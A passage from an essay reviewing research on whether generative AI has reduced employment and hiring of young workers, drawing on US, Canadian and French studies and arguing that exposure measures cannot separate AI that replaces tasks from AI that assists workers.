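*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Using public data, Meng and Chen estimate that young workers' employment in exposed industries has fallen by about 16 percent relative to the trends for older workers and other industries. But they find similar relative falls, of 15 to 18 percent, around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Exposed industries lost older workers too in those periods, whereas recently the number of older workers seems to have held up. In a second data source, the relative fall is about 12 percent by one method and 2 percent by another.

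Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting highly exposed jobs, though workers have continued to lose or leave those jobs at a rate similar to that in other occupations. But it describes a rise in risk since 2019, so some of the rise may have come before ChatGPT.

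In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between companies that use AI intensively and other companies.

None of these studies identifies the integration structure. Exposure scores estimate how much AI could help with the tasks in an occupation, so a call centre with a screening bot gets the same score as one where AI suggests replies. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of job postings at 1,820 listed US companies, comes a little closer to measuring how firms organise work. In the year after ChatGPT's release, companies more exposed to AI reduced their demand for skills in dividing work into tasks, and postings related to this skill fell by 23 percent. But postings describe what a company wants from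 new staff, so they don't show which stages of work it has given to AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen come closest by separating occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them from those where they mainly work with it. Employment declines are concentrated in the first group, while employment is flat or rising in the second, especially for experienced workers. However, the classification used for the main results comes from conversations in the consumer version of Claude, so it wouldn't include a call centre's own sales bot. Meng and Chen find a difference in the same direction, but their estimate is imprecise.

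They also cite research that links companies' adoption of Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. This fits the idea that side-by-side tools make beginners more valuable, but the link may also exist because growing companies buy more software and hire more people. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare hiring at similar companies that use the same AI in different ways.
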